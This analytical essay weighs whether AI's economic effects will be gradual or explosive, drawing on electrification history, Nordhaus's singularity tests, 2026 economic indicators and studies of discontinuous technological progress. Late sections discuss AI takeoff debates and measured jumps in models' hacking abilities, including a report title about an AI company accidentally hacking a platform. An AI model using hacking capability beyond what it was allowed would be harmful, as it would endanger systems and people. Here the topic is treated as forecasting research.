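Around 1990 the economic historian Paul David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, tried to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by comparing them with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's research, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Electricity's share of factory power passed 50% around 1919, about forty years after the first stations opened. David and Wright (2003) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that it reached nearly 80% by 1929.

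The price of power caused part of the delay. Many factories generated their own electricity until utilities built large central plants and connected them over wide areas. The utilities needed political changes to do this, because town governments had regulated them and investors preferred regional networks under state regulation. Electrification sped up only after the real price of purchased power fell substantially between 1914 and 1917.

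The design of existing factories caused the rest of the delay. In a plant built for steam or water power, heavy overhead shafts and belts carried power to the machines. Owners first added electric motors that each turned one section of the shafting, an arrangement called group drive. The building and the layout stayed the same, so the gains were modest. Later, under unit drive, every machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed shafting or the strong walls that held it up, so they could be light, single-story buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Managers could also change one department without stopping the whole plant. But all this required a new factory, and tearing down one that still worked did not pay. Many firms made the change only in the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good.

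Productivity then rose abruptly. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it. In American manufacturing it grew by 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year over the next decade, before slowing to just under 2%. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Factories also needed less capital for each unit of output, especially in the industries that had electrified most.

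David and Wright credit the surge to both electricity and a change in the labor market. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States, but the war and then new laws stopped them. By the early 1920s, real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and employers had begun to hire more carefully and keep workers longer.

Countries that followed the United States could move faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan relied entirely on borrowed technology, and by 1930 its factories were more electrified than those in the United States. Much of the American delay evidently came from having to work out for the first time how to use electric motors, which later adopters did not have to do.

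David later defended the comparison between electricity and computers in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, against skeptics who thought the two technologies had little in common. Electricity took a long time to raise productivity, but the effect then came quickly, with manufacturing going from almost no productivity growth to more than 5% a year within about a decade. Even so, TFP in the whole private economy rose by only about 22% during the 1920s, or 2% a year. A forecaster who expects AI to resemble electricity should expect a long wait and perhaps one decade of unusually fast growth, but nothing close to 30% a year.

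### The argument that AI will take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known recent argument from such cases in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect its effects on the economy and society to unfold over decades, at a pace that institutions can influence. They still consider it important, and compare it with electricity and the internet.

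They divide progress into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, such as an editor that writes computer code. Some people start using the products, and eventually organizations, laws and habits adapt to them. In a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan listed separate speed limits for each stage, so removing one limit would leave the others in place.

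The first premise is that tests of AI overstate its usefulness. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but answering exam questions is not what lawyers do at work. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the easier a skill is to test, the less it resembles professional work.

They also argue that AI must learn many jobs through use. *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman's detailed account of their paper, contrasts AlphaZero, which surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which needed about two decades of road trials. Much of what a company knows is secret or exists only in its employees' habits, so a developer can't simply collect it as training data. If each improvement depends on experience with the last version, slow adoption will also slow invention.

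Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate when its maker tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Even a reliable product may have little effect until its users reorganize their work. Narayanan and Kapoor use the electric factory as an example.

Narayanan and Kapoor also assume two limits on what very capable AI could do. They believe that few tasks resemble chess, where computers far outperform people. For example, they predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. They also expect people to keep specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them, partly because badly controlled systems would be bad for business.

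Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) extends the argument to AI that improves itself. They argue that a better AI design would not remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulation or the need for experiments on people. But they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

History supports some of these premises much better than others. Electrification is good evidence that organizations adapt slowly, but it has no bearing on how far AI can surpass people at forecasting or whether companies will keep paying human supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor also call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", and some of the delay they expect depends on safety rules that governments may not adopt.

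### Where the comparison with electricity may fail

Software spreads faster than machinery. A factory owner had to wait for cheap power and then pay for a new building, whereas a company can give every employee a new AI model on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but they think it has made diffusion only slightly faster, because access was just one of many steps. The history of computers partly supports them. Offices could use spreadsheets without rebuilding, but productivity gains still took about 25 years to appear. However, many of those offices first had to buy computers, which offices today already have.

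AI may also help with its own adoption. Newman suggests that it could adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced employers to restructure them. For example, an AI system might write the software that connects it to a company's records and learn the office's procedures from its files. Firms and countries that adopted AI early could then outcompete the rest, putting pressure on them to adopt it too. Japan's match industry faced similar pressure on a small scale in the 1920s. When two large companies set out to dominate the home market, many small factories survived by buying machines that ran on small electric motors. Such competition is weaker in medicine or law, where newcomers need a license.

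The most serious objection is that a substitute for labor differs from a tool. This also makes steam engines weak precedents for explosive growth. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) gives the example of an aircraft with two pilots. Output per pilot doubles if one of them leaves, but becomes infinite if both do. The post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* makes a similar point about the Industrial Revolution. Workers displaced by machines could move from physical work to mental work, but it is unclear what they would do if machines did the mental work too. A company that replaced staff with AI systems would also avoid much of the retraining that slowed earlier technologies.

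Narayanan's counterexample is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, though Narayanan knows of no particular ability that explains why hospitals still need radiologists. The example is a reason not to assume that a machine will replace workers because it can do their main task. It is weaker evidence about machines that could do every task in the job, including talking to patients and other doctors.

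Critics also dispute the inference itself. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies. The criticism is sound, because a technology that eventually replaced nearly all labor would start by replacing a little of it, so both views predict a slow start.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of technology by their effect on productivity growth. A technology like the light bulb raises growth until everyone has it, and then the effect fades. One like the dynamo raises growth for longer because people keep finding new uses for it, and one like the microscope does so by helping researchers make discoveries. If AI is like the dynamo, electrification is a suitable precedent. If AI is mainly like the microscope,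 its largest effects would come through research, and the time factories took to rebuild for electric power would be much less relevant.

### How far AI had spread by 2026

Figures on the use of AI seem to support both sides because they measure different things. ChatGPT had about 100 million users two months after its release. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) noted that it had only 200 million a year later, and took this as a sign that growth slows once the curious have tried a product. But growth later picked up. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025 (Tech.eu, October 2025, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*) and 1.2 billion, or about one person in seven worldwide, a year later (OpenAI, September 2026, *DevDay 2026 Recap*).

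The evidence better supports Narayanan and Kapoor on how much people use AI. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day, though use rose sharply once GPT-5 began selecting them automatically in August 2025. An earlier survey found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, two years after the first popular products, whereas personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But the survey also implied that AI assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labor productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%.

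Those estimates amount to a gain of about 25% in the hours when people used AI. If AI assisted with 20% of all working hours and the gain stayed the same, output per hour would rise by 5%. Spread over five years, that would add about one percentage point to annual growth. Wide use of AI to assist workers would therefore be a major economic event, but it would fall far short of explosive growth.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* found that firms had quickly adopted language models for writing text, but that only 4% on net expected to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. This figure counts only first-time users, so it would not change if a firm that now drafts emails with AI later used it to do all the work of its accounts department.

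Employment data provide an early test of whether AI is replacing workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) found that, since ChatGPT appeared, overall employment had grown at only slightly different rates in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The differences were clearer among workers aged 22 to 25, who made up 7.4% of employment in the sample. Employment trends were also related to how much people used AI to automate tasks, but not to how much they used it for assistance. This is what we would expect if AI were starting to replace labor, but it is only a correlation, and other changes in hiring may explain some of it.

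Access to AI has spread much faster than electric power did, but firms show little sign yet of the kind of reorganization that made electric power valuable. Four years after ChatGPT's release, most firms may be at the stage factories were at under group drive. American factories stayed at that stage for decades, but firms with good examples to copy, as factories in Britain and Japan had, might move on sooner.

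### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching explosion

Instead of arguing about which technology AI resembles, an economist can ask what the economy would look like shortly before growth exploded. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel Prize for work on climate and long-run growth, built a model to find out. Output in his model depends on labor and on information capital, meaning computers and software, whose quality improves quickly. The growth rate of output is

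g(Y) = α × [g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α) × g(L)

where Y is output, A is the quality of capital, K is its quantity, L is labor, and g stands for the annual growth rate of each. The number α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital, A times K, rises by 1%. In a competitive economy it equals capital's share of income.

The outcome then depends on how easily capital can replace labor, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, firms use about σ percent more capital per worker. When σ is below 1, firms spend a smaller share of their budget on capital, α falls toward 0, and scarce labor holds growth back. When σ is above 1, they spend a larger share on capital and α rises toward 1. Output is then almost proportional to effective capital, and since output also pays for more capital, growth keeps accelerating. In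 a simulation with constant labor, σ at 1.25, and capital quality improving by 10% a year, growth looked ordinary for decades, then rose beyond the range of the chart after about 70 years.

Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data, mostly up to 2014 or 2015. The first was whether σ is above 1, the condition for any explosion. Estimates were too close to 1 to tell, so he called the result ambiguous.

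Productivity growth should also be rising, since the model predicts that output will grow ever faster than labor. Nordhaus found that it had peaked in the 1950s, and total factor productivity grew by only about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. Some technologists thought official statistics were missing the benefits of digital products. Nordhaus reasoned that if they were right, measured productivity should be surging in industries that buy computers and software, because those industries would be getting much more from these products than the statistics recorded. It was not, so the tests for rising productivity growth and for hidden gains were both negative.

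The test of capital's share of income was positive. The share should approach 100% as firms replace labor, and it had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. In the simulation, when the share reached 80%, growth passed 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity. At the recent pace, the share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus warned that nobody knew why the share was rising, and that housing or measurement errors might explain much of the rise.

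Capital per unit of output should also rise faster and faster as cheap, high-quality information capital accumulates. It had been falling slowly since 1960, so this test was negative. The last test was whether information capital makes up a growing share of all capital, because in the model nearly all capital eventually becomes information capital. The share was rising, mostly because of software and other intellectual property, but information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

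Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were spending a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices were falling fastest, which would shift the economy toward its most dynamic industries. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, consumers had shifted slightly away from those goods. He treated this separately from the six tests because changes in demand alone cannot make growth unlimited.

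The list of tests changed between versions of the paper. Nordhaus first circulated it in 2015 with seven indicators, two of which were positive, according to Futurism. An online summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, describes two that he later dropped: capital goods getting cheaper at an increasing rate, and wages accelerating. Neither was happening. The 2017 revision had the six tests above, including the direct estimate of σ and the check for hidden gains, as did the article he published in 2021. In every version, he concluded that the singularity was not near.

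### The Stanford tracker and the figures for late 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now repeats the exercise every month, as part of a set of AI indicators it launched in June (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Its *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) uses three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. It leaves out σ and hidden productivity gains because nobody produces regular, reliable estimates of them.

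The lab stopped using the ratio of capital to output as a test for a different reason. If better machines produce more each, an economy near an explosion might need less capital per unit of output rather than more. During the electrification surge of the 1920s, the ratio fell sharply in American manufacturing. Nordhaus's negative result on this test is therefore weak evidence against an explosion.

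On July 1, 2026, the lab rated its twelve indicators as follows:

| Evidence of an explosion | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labor productivity and energy use; capital's share of spending on electronics; the highest such share in any industry |

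The last two measures track the share of spending that ultimately pays for capital instead of labor, counting the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making more machines with no human work at any stage, which is the loop that explosive growth requires. Both were flat or slightly falling.

Interest rates are on the list because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates neutral in June and mild in July. Nordhaus wrote that real rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, but his equations support the lab's view, since each unit of capital produces more as its quality improves.

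For each indicator, the lab estimates the range of values to expect if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A reading in the top 5% of that range counts as strong evidence, one in the next 15% as mild, and one in the bottom 20% as contradictory. If nothing unusual were happening, about 0.6 of the twelve indicators should be strong and 1.8 mild. The actual counts were two and four, but the 2010 baseline makes this excess less impressive, because any trend that has continued steadily since then will eventually score as strong evidence. The lab describes both of its strong indicators as continuing historical upward trends. They closely resemble the two tests that Nordhaus found positive using data from before ChatGPT existed. The lab itself saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

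Later figures fit the same pattern. Axios (November 2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported a revised annual rate that reflected both consumer spending and business investment in AI. That is fast for a rich country, but it covers only three months, and building a data center adds to output even if the center never makes anyone more productive. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*), a growth rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

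Labor's share of income has changed more. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026) put employee pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. The full year was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The remaining 50.4% is well below Nordhaus's 80%, and it overstates what the owners of capital receive because it includes taxes, depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed. A falling labor share alongside ordinary productivity growth could mean that AI has begun to replace workers, but higher profit margins would produce the same figures.

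### How much warning the data would give

Such data might show a sudden change only once it was under way. But Nordhaus expected plenty of notice, writing that the decline of labor "will flash warning signals". A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?* thought Nordhaus had relied on too little data from too short a period, and on strong assumptions about how technology would change.

His own model can be used to estimate how long the warning would last. In its standard form, the ratio of capital's share of income to labor's share grows at a rate of

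(σ − 1)/σ × growth of effective capital per worker

For capital's share of income to go from 40% to 80%, the ratio of capital's share to labor's must rise sixfold, from 0.67 to 4. If σ, which measures how easily machines can substitute for people, is 1.25 and effective capital grows by 13% a year, that takes about 69 years. If AI made effective capital grow by 50% a year, it would take 18 years. If AI also raised σ to 5, it would take less than five. Nordhaus got a date around 2100 by extending the trend of the last few decades, which assumes that neither σ nor the growth rate of effective capital will change much.

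People who expect an explosion think that both numbers will change. Past estimates of σ measure how well older machines could replace workers, so they are a poor guide to machines that can do almost any job. As in the example of the ten tasks, growth can also stay ordinary until machines take over the last one. Someone who expects explosive growth to begin in 2035 would predict nearly the same figures for 2026 as someone who expects it never to happen, so ordinary figures now should barely change either person's mind. They are much stronger evidence against any forecast that AI would have transformed the economy by this year.

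The tracker would still be useful if a change began slowly. The lab compares full-year averages, so in Hanson's three-year transition to an economy that doubles every year, it might confirm the change with perhaps two years left to respond. The lab deliberately favors direct measures of economic effects over earlier but more speculative signs.

Earlier warning would have to come from measuring what AI systems can do. Narayanan and Kapoor's Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests AI systems that can carry out tasks on their own, and they plan to turn it into a way of detecting when such systems become capable enough to transform particular fields. They think that level of capability is necessary for large effects but not always sufficient. Such a warning will give people more time if capabilities improve steadily than if they arrive in one jump.

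## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trend

How much warning people get before AI transforms a field depends partly on whether AI improves steadily or in sudden jumps. Good performance records for earlier technologies can supply a base rate for such jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) collects these records for 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

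The researchers measure each discontinuity, or jump, by how many years early the progress came. In their example, a measure of performance has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. Only five years have passed, so the invention is 95 years early. In general,

size of jump = (new record − old record) / (past progress per year) − years since the old record

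When a trend grows by a steady percentage, the same formula works with the logarithms of the records. Because the formula ends with a subtraction, a technology that stalls for a century and then returns to its trend in one jump scores zero.

AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggested cases by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. For each case they investigated, the researchers chose something to measure, such as the pounds of cotton that one person could clean in a day, and looked for historical figures. At every new record, they judged what the trend had been until then and applied the formula. They called a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred "large".

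Finally, a researcher judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. The Pyramid of Djoser qualified because it stood 62.5 meters tall, while the tallest structures before it had taken seven thousand years to grow from 5 meters to 13. The Meidum pyramid, built soon afterward, was also more than a thousand years ahead by the formula, but it did not qualify because by then it was unclear how the trend should continue.

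### Ten large jumps

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Only ten events lay behind those large, robust jumps:

| Event | Record it broke | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | About 2,100 |
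| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | About 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | About 230 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives for their weight | About 7,000 |
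| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | About 140 |

Nuclear weapons made one of the biggest jumps. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. The best rating rose from 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, then jumped to about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons. The earlier rise was one doubling every 500 years, and going from 2 to 4,500 takes slightly more than eleven doublings. On these round figures, the bomb came about 5,600 years early, not far from the estimate of 7,000.

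The first transatlantic telegraph cable jumped about 2,100 years ahead of the trend for a message of 140 characters. Before the cable, news from New York reached London by sea, which took more than a week even on the fastest ships. The cable could carry 98 words in 16 hours, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculated that a ship would still have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. The cable worked for only about a month, and a lasting one did not follow until 1866.

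Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. After their discovery in 1911, the highest temperature at which any of them worked rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year. Physicists took the leading theory to mean that this record could not go above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature, and a year later a related compound worked at over 90 kelvin. From then on, the record rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year.

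Some celebrated advances barely show up in the data. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom, was also only a few years ahead of the trend. But the researchers had only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with, so AlexNet is weak evidence either way. American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have come into wide use.

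### What the jumps had in common

Several of the jumps came when a technology that had been improving for years became good enough to compete for the first time. The Wright brothers' airplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged by 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But no airplane could fly that far without stopping until 1919, and by then airplanes were about four times as fast as the record-holding liner.

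The first ballistic missile able to cross the Atlantic was bound to jump ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. Ballistic missiles coast for most of their flight, so they need a speed of about 7,000 knots just to reach the other side. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump. A jump in one trend can therefore be the predictable result of steady progress in another.

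Nuclear weapons and the new superconductors both came out of surprising discoveries in basic science. But by Grace's rough count, the 20th century had about 70 discoveries of similar importance, and the project found no jump from most of them. Nuclear weapons also depended on a threshold, since a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, and on a sudden increase in spending. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

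Other jumps happened because builders sacrificed other qualities for one feature. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about 1 mile. It carried a small payload, wore out its barrels and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city, but that was enough to frighten Parisians, which was its purpose. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds and lost money for years until its owners sold it. It then laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable.

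The figures for all 38 trends fit this pattern. The 16 that tracked a single feature of a product, such as its size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six that came closer to measuring a product's overall performance had a jump of a hundred years. Six trends are too few to establish a rule, but the difference suggests a sudden rise on one AI test is much less surprising than an equally sudden rise in how useful AI is.

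Jumps also tended to mark the start of faster progress. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump would be a reason to expect more fast progress, rather than a lull while the old trend catches up.

### Why the rate is an upper bound

On average, a trend in the collection had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump. AI Impacts calls its figures "a loose upper bound" on how common jumps are in similar technologies, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed abrupt, and a random sample would presumably contain fewer jumps. The bound is loose partly because they followed some trends only briefly and may have missed jumps outside that period. Grace still came away thinking that jumps were more common than she had expected,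 partly because the team had found many where it wasn't looking for them.

At a rate of 0.1% a year, any one measure has a 2% chance of a large jump within twenty years. But a forecaster may worry about several abilities, such as hacking, persuasion or weapons design. With thirty independent measures, the chance of at least one large jump in that time would be about 45%. Abilities that depend on the same AI models are not independent, so the true chance would be lower, but it could still be considerable.

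Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also studied jumps in ship size, tried to reduce the bias by using a list compiled without jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, read about each one and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list.

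Sempere's approach could include inventions for which nobody has a long series of records. In 1905, for instance, a new machine cut the cost of making a gross of glass bottles from $1.80 to between 10 and 12 cents. But his results depend on his own impressions. He suspected that his interest in discontinuities led him to see too many, and guessed that only a third of the 12 would pass a stricter test of size and robustness. That would be 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%.

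A small check supports his guess. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of Sempere's technologies. He had rated seven of them as plausibly having big discontinuities, and AI Impacts' measurements confirmed three. If the same share of his 12 candidates were genuine, about five of the 50 technologies, or 10%, would have had a large, robust jump.

Among technologies that had a big jump, the average wait for the first one was 88 years, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. Sempere used this to estimate a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that jump at all. Multiplying that by 10% gives 0.1% a year for technologies in general. This matches the other project's figure, but the agreement is partly luck, because the two projects counted different things over different periods. Wikipedia's editors also favor important inventions, so his list may still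 contain more jumps than a random one. Both projects suggest that large jumps are uncommon but happen too often to dismiss.

Sempere estimated about a 30% chance that AI will have a large, robust jump, three times his figure for technologies in general. He based the increase on his own judgment of AI and said he had not derived it in any principled way.

### When the answer depends on the graph

The size of a jump depends on the curve the researcher expected the technology to follow. The clearest example is the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship between 1637 and 1876. Tonnage jumped more than ten years ahead of a steady or exponential trend eleven times. But the ships' growth sped up as they got bigger, and there were no such jumps relative to a hyperbolic curve fitted to the same data.

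The choice of curve matters just as much for the *Great Eastern*. The ship was about 400 years ahead of exponential growth in warship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. It could hardly have been further ahead of that curve, which reached infinite ship size in the late 1860s. In fact, by many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Like the hyperbolic curves for population and world output, this one fitted the past well but failed as it approached infinity.

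For explosives, the size of the jump in years depends even more on whether the trend is assumed to be exponential or linear. On the round figures above, nuclear weapons were about 5,600 years ahead of an exponential trend. A straight line through the same figures rises by only 1.5 points in a thousand years, which would put nuclear weapons three million years ahead. They were an abrupt advance on either trend.

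Whether a technology jumped ahead of its trend can depend on what the researcher measures. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in explosive power for their weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were a cheaper way to produce a given explosion. An air force with few planes would care about weight, while a government that could afford thousands of conventional bombers might care more about cost.

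The formula can also miss a dramatic change in pace. Land speed records had been rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year, and around the time of the first jet-propelled cars they began rising by 164. The new records came so quickly that none was ten years ahead of the long-run trend. The number of books produced in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years and began doubling every 43 years shortly after the printing press arrived, yet the researchers found no robust jump.

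A technology can improve smoothly by some measure and still affect the world abruptly. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only indirectly. A minor journal reports progress on some test in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Historians who later found the right scale would see the same rate of progress in both years. Similarly, one critic of the search for discontinuities noted that the arrival of European ships was sudden to the Aztecs, even though ships had improved gradually in Europe for centuries.

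Before choosing what to measure, forecasters should say whom a change would surprise and what those people would need to do about it. For example, a record of ship sizes is useful to a harbor engineer, but someone wondering whether strangers will land next year should measure how far ships can sail.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky thought history showed

In September 2021 Yudkowsky argued about these questions with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano had predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, though it would be far faster than any growth the world economy has had. According to Alexander, Christiano gave a faster takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

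Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to make and nearly as useful, so if many people are working on the invention, someone will build the worse version first. Big surprises come from fields where few people are working, and they become rarer as a field turns into an industry with billions of dollars at stake. He expected AI to develop like computers, airplanes, solar panels and most other technologies. He thought nuclear weapons were the most abrupt case that was at all plausible as a model for AI.

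Yudkowsky thought that such histories look gradual mainly because people choose the measure after the fact. A forerunner with 95% of the technology may have almost none of the effect. He couldn't think of a cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers had built gliders before their powered airplane, but no earlier powered airplane had flown nearly as well.

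Yudkowsky's best example of a threshold was the nuclear reactor. A chain reaction fades if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more, but it can run away if each leads to 1.001. He expected AI that improves AI to have a similar threshold. Christiano replied that an AI that needed a month to improve itself would come before one that needed a day, and would already have changed the world.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but only humans build spacecraft, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a small change in design can produce a vast range of abilities. Christiano answered that evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science or technology. It could therefore have missed easy improvements in those skills for millions of years, whereas AI companies compete to find every improvement that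 makes their products more useful. His reply weakens the analogy considerably, although companies can also overlook improvements.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a shared measurement on the game of Go, which DeepMind's programs mastered between 2015 and 2017. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. By DeepMind's figures, its best program was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress at the earlier rate, made in five years, which put the program 11 years ahead of the trend. After some allowance for extra computing power and flaws in the ratings, Christiano settled on about ten years. Yudkowsky had written in 2016 that AlphaGo, the first of these programs, was at least a decade ahead of the trend.

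Christiano and Yudkowsky roughly agreed that Go programs had jumped about ten years ahead of trend, but they disagreed about what this implied. Christiano attributed the jump to a large laboratory taking over a problem that individual programmers had worked on with little money, and thought this could not happen again once companies were spending heavily on AI. Yudkowsky saw it as evidence that new methods can suddenly make machines much more capable. Chess programs had attracted more effort and improved smoothly, which fits Christiano's explanation, but two games are too few to settle the question.

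Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, later argued that someone in 1800 who learned that a bomb would use entirely new physics should have tried to work out the physics, and would have learned almost nothing from the history of boats and buildings. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that new physics would be a good reason to set past cases aside. But he saw nothing comparable in AI, where he expected the systems that reach human-level intelligence to be larger versions of existing ones. He would start from a probability of about 5% and wait for specific evidence to change it.

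The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun fit Christiano's view that jumps usually occur where they matter little, but the telegraph and nuclear weapons do not. The airplane and the missile show that Yudkowsky's thresholds are real, though in both cases people could have seen the new technology coming. On this evidence, gradual progress is the better default assumption for a heavily funded industry. That assumption deserves much less confidence when an AI system is close to doing something that is useless at 95% and valuable at 100%, such as working without a human supervisor.

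### Measuring AI's jumps in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known software flaws. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

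The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. At 21 organizations, reports of serious flaws in April and May were far above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered the organizations in its program up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In the software tool curl, which other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. As with nuclear weapons, the size of the jump depends on which ability one measures and whether one counts the cost.

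Whether a model is ahead of the trend also depends on whose earlier models form the trend. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, the technology writer Ramez Naam found that on a broader index of AI abilities, Mythos was well above the trend for Anthropic's own models but not above the trend for all companies. On this reading, Anthropic had gone from trailing OpenAI to leading it narrowly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the analysis was meaningful. Someone asking when any company will have a dangerous ability should use the trend for all companies, while a rival of Anthropic might care more about Anthropic's own trend.

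Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier trend in hacking. Two companies made similar leaps within months of each other, which looks more like the start of a faster trend than a fluke. Many of the historical jumps also turned out to be the start of a faster trend.

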